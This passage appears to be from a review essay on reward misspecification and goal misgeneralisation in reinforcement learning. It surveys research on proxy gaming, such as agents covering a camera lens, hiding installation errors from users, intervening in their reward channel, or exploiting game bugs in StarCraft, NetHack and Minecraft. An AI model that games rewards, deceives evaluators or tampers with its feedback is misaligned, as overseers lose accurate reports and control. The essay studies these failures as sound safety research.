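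Within this shape, every reward is a direction, and a policy's return is how far it lies in that direction. Training that climbs the proxy as steeply as possible starts by moving straight in the proxy's direction. If the true reward's direction is less than 90° away, this raises the true reward too. Eventually the path hits a side of the polytope, where some action's probability has reached zero. It then has to follow that side, and moving in this new direction may lower the true reward.

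The blue-blocks robot gives a small example. Suppose it makes a single choice between doing nothing, gathering all four blocks and painting, so that its policies form a triangle. To get a rise followed by a fall, let painting score 5 on the proxy instead of 10, and let the robot start by choosing at random:

| Point on the path | Do nothing | Gather | Paint | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
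| Start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 3 | 1.33 |
| Path reaches the side | 0 | 4/9 | 5/9 | 4.56 | 1.78 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

At first, the robot gathers and paints more often because it is idle less often. Once it is never idle, it can paint more only by gathering less.

The angle between the rewards also depends on the available actions. Without the brush, the triangle shrinks to a line from doing nothing to gathering, and both rewards point the same way along it, so the angle is 0°. With a brush worth 5, the angle is about 71°. With the original brush, worth 10, it is about 97°, so the true reward falls from the start. The angle changes even though the designers' description of each reward is the same in all three cases.

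Designers who cannot remove a harmful action might limit training instead. Karwowski and colleagues propose stopping when the proxy's rate of improvement falls so low that the next step might reduce the true reward. Their rule requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and true rewards, and it stops training when the rate, as a fraction of its maximum, falls below sin θ. For the weaker brush, θ is 71°, so the threshold is about 0.95. The rate falls from 1 to about 0.19 at the side of the triangle, so training stops there with a true reward of 1.78, whereas a robot with no brush can train to the end and earn 4. In their experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true reward but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

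To see how common such falls are, they generated small decision processes of several kinds, including grids, trees and random transitions, and drew random pairs of rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases as the pressure to maximise the proxy increased.

They also varied the number of actions on its own. The effect, which they call surprisingly significant, was statistically significant but small. The correlation between the number of actions and the size of the fall was −0.06, so more actions went with slightly smaller falls. By their fitted line, the average fall is about 0.0085 with 2 actions and 0.0070 with 16, on a scale where the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. The angle between the rewards correlated much more strongly with the fall, at 0.29.

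The small effect is consistent with the blue-blocks example, because the researchers drew their actions' effects at random. A random action is no more likely to serve the proxy at the expense of the true reward than the other way round. The brush matters because it produces blue without producing blocks. So the number of actions an agent has is a poor guide to whether it will game a proxy, and designers need to check how each action affects the proxy and the true reward.

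In the comments on a forum post about the paper, also titled *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, John Wentworth objects that Goodhart's law is about generalisation, not approximation. He argues that a proxy close to the true reward everywhere is fairly safe to maximise, but real proxies stop tracking the true reward in new circumstances. When the British offered a bounty for dead snakes, people began to farm snakes, and the number of dead snakes stopped even roughly measuring what the British wanted.

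One of the researchers replied that the angle treats all states and actions alike, however rarely they occur. Two rewards can therefore seem close in everyday behaviour but be far apart by this measure. On this reading, the snake bounty was a bad proxy from the start, because farming snakes was always possible. This does little to help a designer who can observe only current behaviour, because an action nobody has used yet does not appear in the data.

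### Power-seeking and the choice of encoding

The interface also affects incentives when we don't know the agent's reward. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2021 proof that optimal policies tend to seek power in most decision processes and for most reward functions. Roughly, this is because an agent that keeps many outcomes within reach is more likely to get the one its reward favours.

Suppose that in Pac-Man without its usual score, moving left takes the player into a ghost and ends the game in a single final state, while moving right leaves three other final states within reach. The discount factor is close to one, so only the final state matters, and we draw a reward for each final state at random from the same distribution. Each of the four is equally likely to be the best, so three quarters of reward functions favour moving right.

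A sceptic can ask why the ghost's victory counts as one state. If it counted as a million states, only three in 1,000,003 reward functions would favour moving right, and nearly all optimal players would run into the ghost. The tendency to stay alive would then seem to depend on how we describe the game.

But as with the broken plates in the kitchen, the number of states depends on the encoding. The ghost's victory counts as a million states only if the program receives a million different inputs after losing.

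The sceptic would be right about some possible interfaces. Suppose each observation includes a log of every key the player has pressed, including those pressed after the game ends. Every sequence of key presses then leads to a different state, so a dead player has as many distinguishable futures as a living one. If we draw a separate reward at random for each state, the tendency to avoid the ghost disappears.

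A forecast about the agents designers will build can take their choice of encoding into account, even if that choice is subjective, as a sceptic might object. For each encoding they might use, we can ask which rewards they are likely to give, and then work out what optimal policies tend to do. We may not know which encoding they will use, but this is ordinary uncertainty about a fact. The answer would plausibly be much the same for most realistic encodings, but this argument does not establish that.

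In the log example, few designers would reward an agent differently for each sequence of useless key presses. If the reward ignores the log, we can merge all the states that differ only in their logs, and by the homomorphism result the agent's optimal behaviour is the same as if the log did not exist. The prediction about power-seeking is therefore less sensitive to odd encodings, but more sensitive to assumptions about which rewards people will choose. The prediction also covers only optimal policies, so it leaves open which goals a trained agent would have.

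### A controlled test

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, varied the interface of trained agents. They trained agents on proxies in four simulated environments (road traffic, the response to a COVID epidemic, insulin treatment for diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid) and scored them by the true reward. Five of their nine proxies led to a fall in true reward as agents became more capable.

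"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" examines how reward hacking depends on "optimization power", meaning the range of policies an agent can effectively search. This is close to what we have called its policy set, although it also depends on the agent's ability to learn. The experiments mostly varied the size of the agent's neural network. In one traffic task, the agent controlled a car joining a busy motorway, and its proxy was the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small networks merged, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the slip road, so the many cars already on the motorway kept moving. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average commute time, which the true reward penalized.

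To vary the action space, they kept the size of the network fixed and made the agent's control of its car coarser by rounding its chosen acceleration, which could be any number, to the nearest multiple of a step size ε. With ε = 0.5, for example, an output of 0.8 became 1.0 and 0.6 became 0.5. As they made the steps finer, the proxy reward stayed roughly constant while the true reward fell.

This result fits the view that more precise actions can make a proxy more dangerous, but it differs from the blue-blocks example, where the brush raised the highest available proxy score from 4 to 10. In the traffic experiment, finer control barely changed the proxy score, so the agents did not give up true reward to get a higher proxy score. They seem to have learned policies that matched the proxy scores of agents with coarser control but earned less true reward. When two policies have nearly the same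 proxy score, which one an agent learns may depend on the learning algorithm and on which is easier to find with the available actions. The experiment therefore shows that the action space affected what training produced, but it is weaker evidence that finer control changed which policy was best.

Pan and colleagues varied the agent's observations in the COVID simulation. Each day, the agent could raise, lower or maintain social-distancing rules, which had five levels. It received test results but not the true number of infections, so the researchers gave it better information by increasing the rate of random testing. The proxy reward combined the number of infections with the severity of the rules, and the true reward also included the political cost of the rules. With more testing, agents earned a similar proxy reward and a slightly lower true reward.

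A comparison of large and small networks in the same simulation suggests a possible explanation. The larger network imposed strict rules earlier, before many people were in intensive care. This kept illness and restrictions low on average, but the public would see strict rules with little sign of an epidemic. More testing might also make it easier to act early, although Pan and colleagues do not report whether it did.

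If this explanation is right, better sensors lowered the true reward because they gave the agent information that helped it raise the proxy, which left out the political damage the rules caused. Withholding that information would be an odd way to protect the true reward, since the agent also needs it to control the epidemic. Penalizing political damage in the reward would address the problem more directly.

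Each of these interface experiments used only one environment, and the effect of the observations was small. Nobody appears to have replicated either one directly. Pan and colleagues did not run an interface swap, so their experiments do not test the learned-goal claim.

Ordinary checks on a proxy can fail to reveal that an agent could game it. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 runs of each agent they checked, both early in training and when the proxy reward was highest. The correlation was positive in most cases, even where agents went on to hack the proxy. A designer may therefore test a proxy on a weak agent, find that it works well, and then give the agent new tools or write access to files, allowing behaviour the test never covered.

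### Changing the actions to block a strategy

Researchers have also deliberately changed agents' actions to stop a strategy from working, for example in Atari games. In the standard simulator, the same sequence of moves always leads to the same result, so an agent can score well by memorising a sequence without looking at the screen. An algorithm called *The Brute* does this by recording every sequence it tries and repeating the best one, with occasional random changes.

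*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) proposes "sticky actions" as a remedy for memorised plans. At each step, the simulator repeats the agent's previous action instead of the new one with probability ς. With ς = 0.25, a memorised plan that changes move twenty times has a 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, chance of playing out exactly. An agent that watches the screen can notice a repeated move and correct for it.

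The researchers trained three algorithms with and without sticky actions. These were the scores of the Brute and of DQN, a neural network that learns from the screen:

| Game | Brute, normal | Brute, sticky | DQN, normal | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

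In Asterix and Space Invaders, memorising was the better strategy until the researchers made the actions unreliable, without changing the score or the rules. They had also considered starting each game from a random position, but the rest of the game would still be predictable, so an agent could still exploit a bug in Q\*bert with a perfectly timed sequence of moves.

In a comparison included in *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for reinforcement learning research, sticky actions usually lowered the scores of both DQN and a stronger algorithm called Rainbow. Rainbow still did better than DQN.

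An earlier experiment by Hausknecht and Stone, which *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* reproduces, comes closer to an interface swap. They used an evolutionary algorithm to train some agents in predictable games and others in games with some random disturbance, then tested both kinds with and without the disturbance. The agents from predictable games did better when the games were predictable and much worse when they were not. The agents carried over a way of playing from training, either by rote or by reacting to the screen. Both kinds were still playing for points, so the result does not show that they had acquired different goals.

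### Actions the designers did not know they had provided

A designer can remove an action only after noticing that the agent has it. In several cases collected in *AI Finds A Way*, agents had more policies available than the designers thought. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, the hiders built shelters from boxes and walls, and the seekers learned to climb onto a box and "surf" it to the shelter. They could do this because agents moved by applying a force to their own bodies, even when they were not standing on the ground. The designers had thought of this action as walking, but it also let an agent on top of a box move the box.

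Researchers trained a team of agents to fight small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. The agents learned to run out of the area in which the training software controlled them. The game's built-in AI then took over their units and fought competently. The agents' rewards rose, and the researchers at first thought they were learning to fight. The agents had no action called "hand over control", but a movement command had this effect at the boundary of the area. The researchers fixed the problem by changing what happened at the boundary.

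The timing of an agent's actions can also affect whether it can game a proxy. In the training method PAIRED, an adversary designs challenges for two other agents and is rewarded more when one, the antagonist, does well and the other, the protagonist, does badly. Both agents are meant to face the same challenges, so that the gap in their scores reflects a difference in skill. When researchers tried PAIRED on simulated robots, they let the adversary change the resistance of a robot's joints during the run. The adversary appeared to detect which agent it was facing, and made the task harder for the protagonist and easier for the antagonist. The researchers did not establish exactly how it told the two apart, but it could not have reacted to them if it had been required to fix the whole challenge before either agent moved.

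The boundary is even harder to draw for physical machines. Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that would oscillate at 25,000 cycles per second. The algorithm could connect transistors by setting switches on a board, but the researchers had left out the capacitors that such a circuit normally needs. It produced a circuit that scored nearly perfectly but did not oscillate stably. The circuit used the board's printed tracks as an aerial and amplified radio waves from computers in the laboratory. The scoring rule rewarded any strong signal that looked steady for two milliseconds, and some of the amplified radio signals did. The researchers had provided the switches for building circuits, but by setting them the algorithm also gave the circuit a new sensor.

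These cases show that an exploit can depend on details of the interface that seem unrelated to the reward. But they are anecdotes, and in most of them nobody trained a matching agent without the action the exploit relied on. They also come from a collection of surprising results, so we can't use them to estimate how often such details matter.

An exploit can also be available for a long time before any agent uses it. In the dungeon game NetHack, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. The agent succeeded 40% of the time, but it did so by staying on the first level and eating a yellow mould that causes hallucinations. Monsters' appearances change at random while the agent is hallucinating, and the reward function gave credit whenever a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle. Earlier algorithms in the same environment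 had not found this trick. The researchers thought theirs did because it explored more effectively, helped by a reward based on a language model's judgement of what looks like progress.

Agents with the same actions and the same reward can still differ in whether they game the reward. In a project on Minecraft, agents used a keyboard and mouse, as people do. A player can make an item appear without crafting it by clicking on it in the recipe book and closing the inventory at the right moment. The item is useless, but the reward function counted it. An agent that had first learned to imitate a wide range of human play discovered this trick during reinforcement learning and failed to learn even how to make a wooden pickaxe. Another agent, which had learned to imitate only the first few minutes of human games, did not have this problem. The researchers hypothesize that the second agent already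 had a stronger habit of gathering materials and crafting real tools.

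## Can an agent learn a goal about something it cannot observe?

The robot with the blue paint could earn a high score because a program that counts blue cannot distinguish a painted table from a table of blue blocks. States of the world that give the same observation are *aliased*. For example, a black image from a cleaning robot's camera could come from a clean room at night, a dirty room at night, or a cloth over the lens.

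*What You See Isn't Always What You Want*, a 2019 forum post by Alex Turner, argues that we may be unable to get what we want by rewarding momentary observations, because of aliasing, where different situations produce the same observation. Turner imagines a function that takes an image and returns the rating that a wise and moral person would give it after long reflection. Even this function could not reliably rate a black image, because whether the image is good depends on what else is going on. Similarly, an image of people dying could be real or a perfect fake.

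A reward on images can therefore encourage good behaviour only indirectly, if doing what the designers want happens to be the best way to get highly rated images. This depends on how the world changes as the agent acts, so Turner concludes that a reward function is aligned or misaligned only relative to a particular environment.

Suppose a robot spends ten steps in a dirty room and receives a reward of 1 for each step in which its camera shows no dirt. The true reward is 1 for each step in which the room is clean:

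| Policy | Steps before the dirt leaves the view | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Never leaves | 0 | 0 |
| Clean the room | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Hang a photograph of the clean room in front of the lens | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Cover the lens with a cloth | 1 | 9 | 0 |

The best policy is to cover the lens. If the camera sat behind a panel that took three steps to open, covering the lens would return only 6 and cleaning would be the best policy, even though the reward and the images are the same in both cases.

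The designers could stop rewarding black images, but the photograph is a harder problem because it looks exactly like the clean room. Let c be the reward for an image of a clean room and d the reward for an image of a dirty one. Cleaning returns 3d + 7c and the photograph returns 2d + 8c, so the photograph returns c − d more. Cleaning beats the photograph only if d is greater than c, but then doing nothing returns 10d and beats both. No choice of c and d makes cleaning the single best policy. In the comments, Turner stresses that the real worry is that a reward function whose optimal policy does good things might not exist.

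The example gives the designers very few images to work with. If the camera also showed the mop at work, they could give those images a reward of 1 too. Cleaning would then return 10 and the photograph 8, but waving a dry mop in front of the lens might also return 10. Turner accepts that the problem is probably less severe when observations are rich. It disappears when the agent observes everything, at least in finite, deterministic worlds, because some reward on single observations then makes a desirable policy the only optimal one. The argument also does not apply to methods that grade sequences of observations, or that update the agent using something other than a reward on single observations.

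Finally, the argument concerns farsighted agents that can compute the best policy, so it supports the claim about incentives. A robot that never tries the cloth during training may just learn to clean, and the argument does not establish what goal that robot would have.

### Rewards on histories

A reward that depends on several images can distinguish covering the lens from cleaning, because the camera shows the cloth approaching just before the image goes black. Suppose the designers base the reward on the robot's last n images and set it to zero if any of them shows the cloth. Covering the lens then returns 10 − n, so a window of four images is enough to make cleaning the better policy.

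But if the room gets dirty again every ten steps, the robot has to spend three of every ten steps cleaning, so cleaning returns 700 over 1,000 steps. Covering the lens, which the robot needs to do only once, returns 1,000 − n. Cleaning now returns more only if the window is longer than 300 images. This fits Turner's remark that his argument seems to hold for rewards on the last n observations unless n is "ridiculously large".

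Basing the reward on the complete history avoids this limit, but different events can also produce the same history. Suppose the robot switches off the light, hangs the photograph and switches the light back on. The camera records a dirty room, then darkness, then a clean room, just as it would if the robot had cleaned in the dark. The designers would need another record, such as the commands the robot sent to its arm, to tell the two cases apart.

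In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau consider what four kinds of ideal agent would do with a *delusion box*, which lets an agent replace its observations of the world with any others it chooses. A reinforcement-learning agent sets the box to show it the maximum reward. An agent whose goal is a function of its whole observation history sets the box to produce the shortest history that counts as success, so basing reward on complete observation histories does not prevent the agent from deluding itself here. An agent that tries to predict its observations uses the box to make them trivially predictable. An agent that seeks knowledge by ruling out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can avoids constant use of the box, because it learns little from observations it wrote itself.

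Ring and Orseau work out a level of confidence in the box's existence above which a reinforcement-learning agent will use it. Let p be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and r̄ its average reward if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth more than p. Not using it is worth less than pr̄ + (1 − p), since the agent can get at most 1 per step if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box by the time p exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). For a robot that averages 0.7 by cleaning, this threshold is about 0.77.

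Ring and Orseau present these results as "arguments", not theorems. The delusion box also gives an agent far more control over its inputs than any real robot has. Turner's argument requires much less control, since a robot can hang a photograph with the same arm it uses to mop.

### Goals about a model of the world

Three of these agents use the delusion box because their goals concern their own inputs. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes giving agents a different kind of goal. The agent first learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations, and then judges outcomes by what the model implies about the state of the world. The utility of a history h is

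u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) u_q(h, z), summed over every possible sequence z of hidden states,

where q is the model the agent has learned. People seem to do something similar when they care about a dog in another room. They cannot see or hear the dog, but they have a belief about how it is.

In Hibbard's main example, the agent's goal concerns a variable it never directly observes. The world has three on-off variables, s, r and v. At each step, r takes the old value of s, and v takes the old value of r. The new value of s is "on" if the old r and v differed and "off" if they matched, with a 1% chance of the reverse. The agent sees s and v but not r, and it scores 1 whenever its output equals r. It can also overwrite what it sees, which gives it a simple delusion box.

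The agent can nevertheless discover r. The values of s and v usually run through a repeating sequence of seven steps, but two on-off variables have only four combinations, so something else must keep track of the place in the sequence. If the agent overwrites its view for a few steps and then stops, the sequence is usually at the step it would have reached anyway. This suggests that the missing variable is in the world rather than in the agent's inputs. The shortest model that fits these observations contains a third variable that behaves like r.

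Once it has this model, the agent has a reason not to overwrite its view. With a clear view, it always knows r, which equals the value of s one step earlier. If it overwrites its view, its guesses about r soon become only 99% reliable and eventually no better than a coin toss. In a second example, where the goal concerns a variable the agent normally sees, using the box constantly lowers its average score from 0.875 to 0.5.

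We can apply this to the cleaning robot by making its utility depend on whether its model implies that the room is clean. If the model correctly predicts that a cloth over the lens leaves the dirt where it is, covering the lens is worth 0 and cleaning is worth 7. The robot might not need to see the floor, just as the kitchen robot whose camera shows only the sink could infer from its arm movements that the cupboard is full. So an agent can have a goal about something it cannot directly observe, as long as it has other evidence about it.

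This approach requires designers to describe the target before the agent has learned its model, and their description might match nothing in the model, or several things. Hibbard says the method will not work in arbitrary environments, and he supports the method with two examples but no general proof. The model also has to be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a shorter account of the same idea, gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry their hair with it.

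Even an agent with a good model might have a flawed concept of the target. Readers of Turner's post discuss an agent meant to produce as many diamonds as possible. It might recognise only stones with the classic cut shape, or fill the world with strange objects that it wrongly counts as diamonds. One reader is optimistic that work on image classifiers, which can be fooled by small changes to an image, will help fix such errors. Turner suspects that the problem may be fundamentally intractable.

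*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems for agents that are part of the world they act on, describes a related design in which the agent uses its current reward function to judge the predicted outcome of each plan. An agent that tries to get a high output from its reward function has a reason to tamper with it, but under this design a plan to rewrite the function will usually score badly. The design does not help if the function judges predicted images, since the agent would correctly predict that the photograph looks like a clean room. The function has to judge the predicted state of the room, which brings back the problem of specifying the goal.

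### Learning the goal from feedback

In Hibbard's examples, a designer writes the goal into the agent. It is harder to show that an agent would learn such a goal from rewards.

Suppose the designers inspect the room themselves and send the robot a reward when it is clean. The robot might conclude that they want a clean room, or that they want the reward itself to be sent. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that no observation can refute the second hypothesis, because every reward the robot has received fits both. An agent that takes the second hypothesis seriously has an incentive to control how its rewards are sent.

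The agent with the delusion box seeks a high reward signal by definition. The agent that Cohen and colleagues describe treats the signal as evidence about something else, but it can never rule out that the signal itself is the goal. Their argument relies on a few assumptions about the agent, and it shows only that the data fit both hypotheses. Which one a trained agent would favour depends on its inductive biases. The argument therefore gives us reason to doubt that reward alone can guarantee the intended goal, but it does not show that training usually produces an agent that seeks the signal.

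*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) examines when an agent could learn the true reward from unreliable feedback. In the paper's model, each state has a true reward, and a corruption function turns it into the reward the agent observes. For example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum reward.

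Without some assumption about the corruption, the robot cannot know whether to trust the reward it observes in the shower. For any world with true rewards between 0 and 1, there is a mirror world in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. The robot cannot tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both. If it earns a total true reward of 7 over ten steps in one world, it earns 3 in the other. Everitt and colleagues use this to prove that every agent's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

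An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent learns the reward of a state only by being in that state, so if the state inflates the observed reward, the agent has no other feedback to check it against. The remedy is to let the agent also learn about states it is not in. For example, someone in the kitchen could tell the robot the true reward for standing in the shower, or the robot could learn it from stories about how people live. Suppose that at most q states corrupt the feedback an agent receives while it is in them. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent able to move freely between states can learn the true reward of any state if it gets feedback about that state either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states. With q = 1, three states are enough, because at least two of the three reports must be right.

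This could solve the covered-camera problem. While the robot is in the hall, a person can tell it that a dirty room with a covered camera is worth nothing, so it can learn this without seeing the dirt. However, the theorem assumes that the robot knows which state it is in, so it would have to remember covering the lens. It also assumes that errors in the feedback depend on where the robot receives it. If the person wrongly believes that the robot always cleans before covering its camera, the robot will get the same wrong feedback in every room, and the majority vote will be wrong too.

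Feedback from other places does not remove the ambiguity that Cohen and colleagues describe. A robot could take everything it hears in the hall as evidence that what matters is what people say there. Everitt and colleagues rule this out by assuming that most feedback matches the true reward.

When an agent cannot get richer feedback, Everitt and colleagues suggest that it choose at random among states with a high observed reward. The agent then loses at most about 0.06 per step on average, provided that at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, good states are plentiful, and it can stay in any state it chooses. But this would help the cleaning robot little, because it has only three ways to get a high reward and two of them leave the room dirty.

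### Whose view is limited?

In the cleaning example, the camera supplies both the robot's observations and the images used to compute the reward. Suppose instead that an inspector who can see the whole room decides the reward, while the robot still sees only through its camera. Covering the lens then yields 0, so the robot has no incentive to do it. If the robot sees the whole room and the inspector sees only the camera feed, covering the lens yields 9 again.

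The incentive to cover the lens therefore comes from the evaluator's limited view. The agent's own limited view causes other problems, such as not knowing where the dirt is or when the job is finished. Better sensors on the agent may help with these problems, but they don't let the evaluator see any more.

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study agents that see more than their evaluators. The agents are trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of runs, a program infers from their choices how much each run is worth, and the agent learns to maximise that inferred value. In one example, an assistant that is installing software can send error messages where the user will not see them. A user who sees no errors doesn't know whether the assistant hid a failed installation or left the system untouched. If the user is optimistic that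 nothing failed, the assistant learns to hide errors.

In this model, raters form a belief about what happened in each of two runs and compare the returns they expect under that belief. If the expected returns differ by D, the rater prefers the better-looking run with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βD)), where β measures how consistently the rater chooses. Training on such comparisons favours the policy that looks best to the raters.

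To see what this does, suppose a rater watches the cleaning robot through its camera. When the feed goes black, the rater thinks the robot is equally likely to have cleaned the room, for a return of 7, or to have left it dirty, for a return of 0. The camera also misses one corner of the room, and the rater assumes a loss of 2 unless the robot spends a step showing that the corner is clean:

| What the robot does | True return | Rater's estimate |
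|---|---|---|
| Fails to clean, in full view | 0 | 0 |
| Fails to clean, with the lens covered | 0 | 3.5 |
| Cleans the whole room | 7 | 5 |
| Cleans the whole room, then shows the corner | 6 | 6 |

With β = 1, the rater prefers the hidden failure to the visible one about 97% of the time. Lang and colleagues call hiding a failure like this *deceptive inflation*, because the robot appears to do better than it does. They call the behaviour in the last row *overjustification*, because the robot gives up true reward to make a better impression. They prove that if a given state always produces the same observation for the raters, a policy that looks best to them but is not truly optimal must show at least one of these behaviours.

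A rater who knew exactly what policy the robot followed and reasoned perfectly would not be fooled, but Lang and colleagues regard such a rater as unrealistic. They also consider a system that knows what its raters believe and uses this to interpret their choices. This is sometimes enough to recover the true returns, up to a constant that does not affect behaviour. In other cases, even unlimited comparisons leave several possibilities for the returns. Their theorem supports the claim about incentives, because it concerns the policy that raters score highest. An assistant that learned to hide errors might be aiming at approval, or it might only have a habit that approval once reinforced.

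### Flies or specks?

Philosophers have long debated a similar problem about animals. A frog snaps at small dark specks that move across its view. In its usual habitat many of these are flies, but the frog will also snap at a pellet. The debate is mostly about what the signal in the frog's brain represents, but an answer would also help to say whether the frog is aiming at flies or specks.

According to some theories, a signal represents whatever reliably causes it. In their simplest form, these theories can't explain how the frog could mistake a pellet for a fly, since pellets cause the signal as reliably as flies do. In Jerry Fodor's version, the signal represents the cause on which the other causes depend. Flies trigger the snap only because they look like specks, but specks would trigger it even if none of them were flies. This suggests that the frog's goal is to catch specks.

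Other theories appeal to biological function. Ruth Millikan focuses on what the frog's ancestors had to catch for snapping to help them survive, which is food. Karen Neander focuses on what the frog's visual system evolved to detect, which she thinks is closer to small, dark, moving things. Fodor objected that natural selection cannot settle the question, because where all the specks are flies, frogs that aim at specks and frogs that aim at flies eat the same meals. Reward likewise cannot distinguish between two goals that earn the same return throughout training.

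Fred Dretske suggested that if an animal can detect food in several independent ways, and can learn new ones, the food explains its behaviour and no single stimulus does. Suppose a cleaning robot has a camera and can detect grit under its wheels. If it relies on its wheels to find dirt when someone covers the camera, a goal about the floor explains its behaviour better than a goal about images. On this view, an agent with more senses may be a better candidate for having goals about the world.

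The robot might instead just want all of its sensors to report no dirt. One could test this by giving it an easy way to disable every sensor at once. A robot that aims at a clean floor has the same reason to refuse that Hibbard's agent has to keep its view clear.

In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz (2024) questions whether we can separate what an agent cares about from how it divides up the possibilities. In one example, Hamza always chooses whichever option he thinks is best for birds. When he buys windows, he compares single with double glazing, although he knows that a visible coating matters much more to birds. On Aronowitz's view, if Hamza consistently fails to draw the distinctions that matter to birds, he is ambivalent about them, rather than caring about them but thinking badly about the choice.

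Aronowitz argues that the ways people divide up possibilities contain information about values that we could not derive from their explicit values. For example, Masha has given up a religious Jewish life but still plans lunch by asking whether to have meat or dairy. Language also affects how people divide things up. In one experiment, French speakers were more likely than German speakers to mark the start of a new event when a moving figure changed direction. Such divisions have understandable causes outside a person's current values, and they affect what the person does. Aronowitz concludes that they are part of valuing something.

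Someone could accept this evidence and still say that Masha has an old habit of thought and no lingering attachment to the rule. The disagreement is partly about whether anything that systematically guides choice counts as caring. Aronowitz limits the claim to humans and other agents with limited computing power and a similar gap between their values and their divisions. The claim does not apply to a maze-solving robot if its designers chose its divisions to suit a fixed reward. But if the argument is right about limited agents, a robot that learned to ignore window coatings could lack some concern for birds, even if it always chose the option it rated best for them.

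Conversely, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) propose in *Goals and the Structure of Experience* that goals determine which experiences an agent treats as alike. They call each group of equivalent experiences a *telic state*. For example, if you only want to get to the park, every route there is equivalent, but if you also want coffee, the routes that pass a café form a separate group.

Amir, Niv and Langdon (2023), in *States as goal-directed concepts*, define an experience as a sequence of observations and actions, and a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over experiences. Distributions with the same rank form one telic state. They inferred goals from the behaviour of rats choosing between two wells of sugar water. The inferred goals gave more weight to large drinks and short waits than goals fitted to random choices did. This shows that the method can recover plausible goals,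 but not that those goals shaped how the rats represented the task.

The framework also takes the agent's possible observations and actions as given, although Amir and colleagues suggest that goals may help explain these too. A ranking of experiences can group different observations together, but it cannot separate situations that produce identical experiences. If someone hung a perfect photograph of a clean room in front of the robot's camera overnight, and the robot had no other way to detect the dirt, its experience would belong to the same telic state as if the room were clean.

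## When several goals fit the training, does the encoding of observations decide which one is learned?

When two goals earn the same return throughout training, something other than the reward must determine which one an agent learns. One candidate is how its observations are encoded, because an agent may learn to pursue a feature more easily when it is included directly in its input than when the agent has to infer it.

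Langosco and colleagues found that agents trained on their coin game with the coin placed randomly in just 2% of levels missed it much less often than agents trained with the coin always at the end. The encoding can therefore matter only where the training data fit more than one goal.

The same researchers built a maze and rewarded agents for reaching a yellow diagonal line, which appeared in a different place each time. They then tested the agents in mazes with a red line and a yellow gem. The agents went to the gem in 89% of 102 runs, excluding runs in which they had to cross the red line to reach it. If the designers wanted the agents to seek lines, the agents had learned the wrong goal. They seem to have learned to pursue colour more than shape.

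### How a colour format can look like a preference

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, examined the images that agents in this maze received. The game draws a 512 × 512 pixel image but shrinks it to 64 × 64 before passing it to the agent. In the largest mazes, each square is then only two or three pixels wide. They found that shrinking the image erased the line about half the time and the gem only about 20% of the time. This weakens the original result, because an agent can't choose a line that is missing from its observation. The red line also had a few yellow pixels on it.

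They therefore built a smaller 5 × 5 maze in which both objects were always visible and had pure colours. It had no dead ends, so an agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. Training an agent took about 40 minutes of computing time instead of 40 hours, which let them train more than 1,000 agents and test them on more than 10 million episodes.

To measure an agent's preference, they counted how often it reached each object first in 1,000 new mazes. An agent heading for a line stepped on the other object by accident about 20% of the time when that object was invisible, so they treated 80% as a full preference. They also checked that agents were still competent. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random.

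Ramanauskas and Şimşek first trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, varying only the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training mazes. Most of these agents preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment. But when the line was green, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. Neither line is yellow, so a general preference for colour over shape cannot explain the difference.

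Their explanation starts with how computers store colour. An image in the usual RGB format consists of three grids of numbers, called channels, which record the amounts of red, green and blue at each pixel. Yellow has no channel of its own, and is stored as red plus green. On a black background, the channels contain the following:

| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
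| Yellow line (training) | Line | Line | Nothing |
| Yellow gem | Gem | Gem | Nothing |
| Red line | Line | Nothing | Nothing |
| Green line | Nothing | Line | Nothing |

During training, an agent can find the yellow line by reading only the red channel or only the green one. Suppose it learns to read the green channel. When it faces a red line and a yellow gem, the green channel contains only the gem, so the agent goes there and seems to prefer colour. When it faces a green line and a yellow gem, the green channel contains both objects, and the line looks exactly as it did in training. The agent goes to the line and seems to prefer shape, although it has followed the same rule both times. An agent that learned to read the red channel would make the opposite choice in each test.

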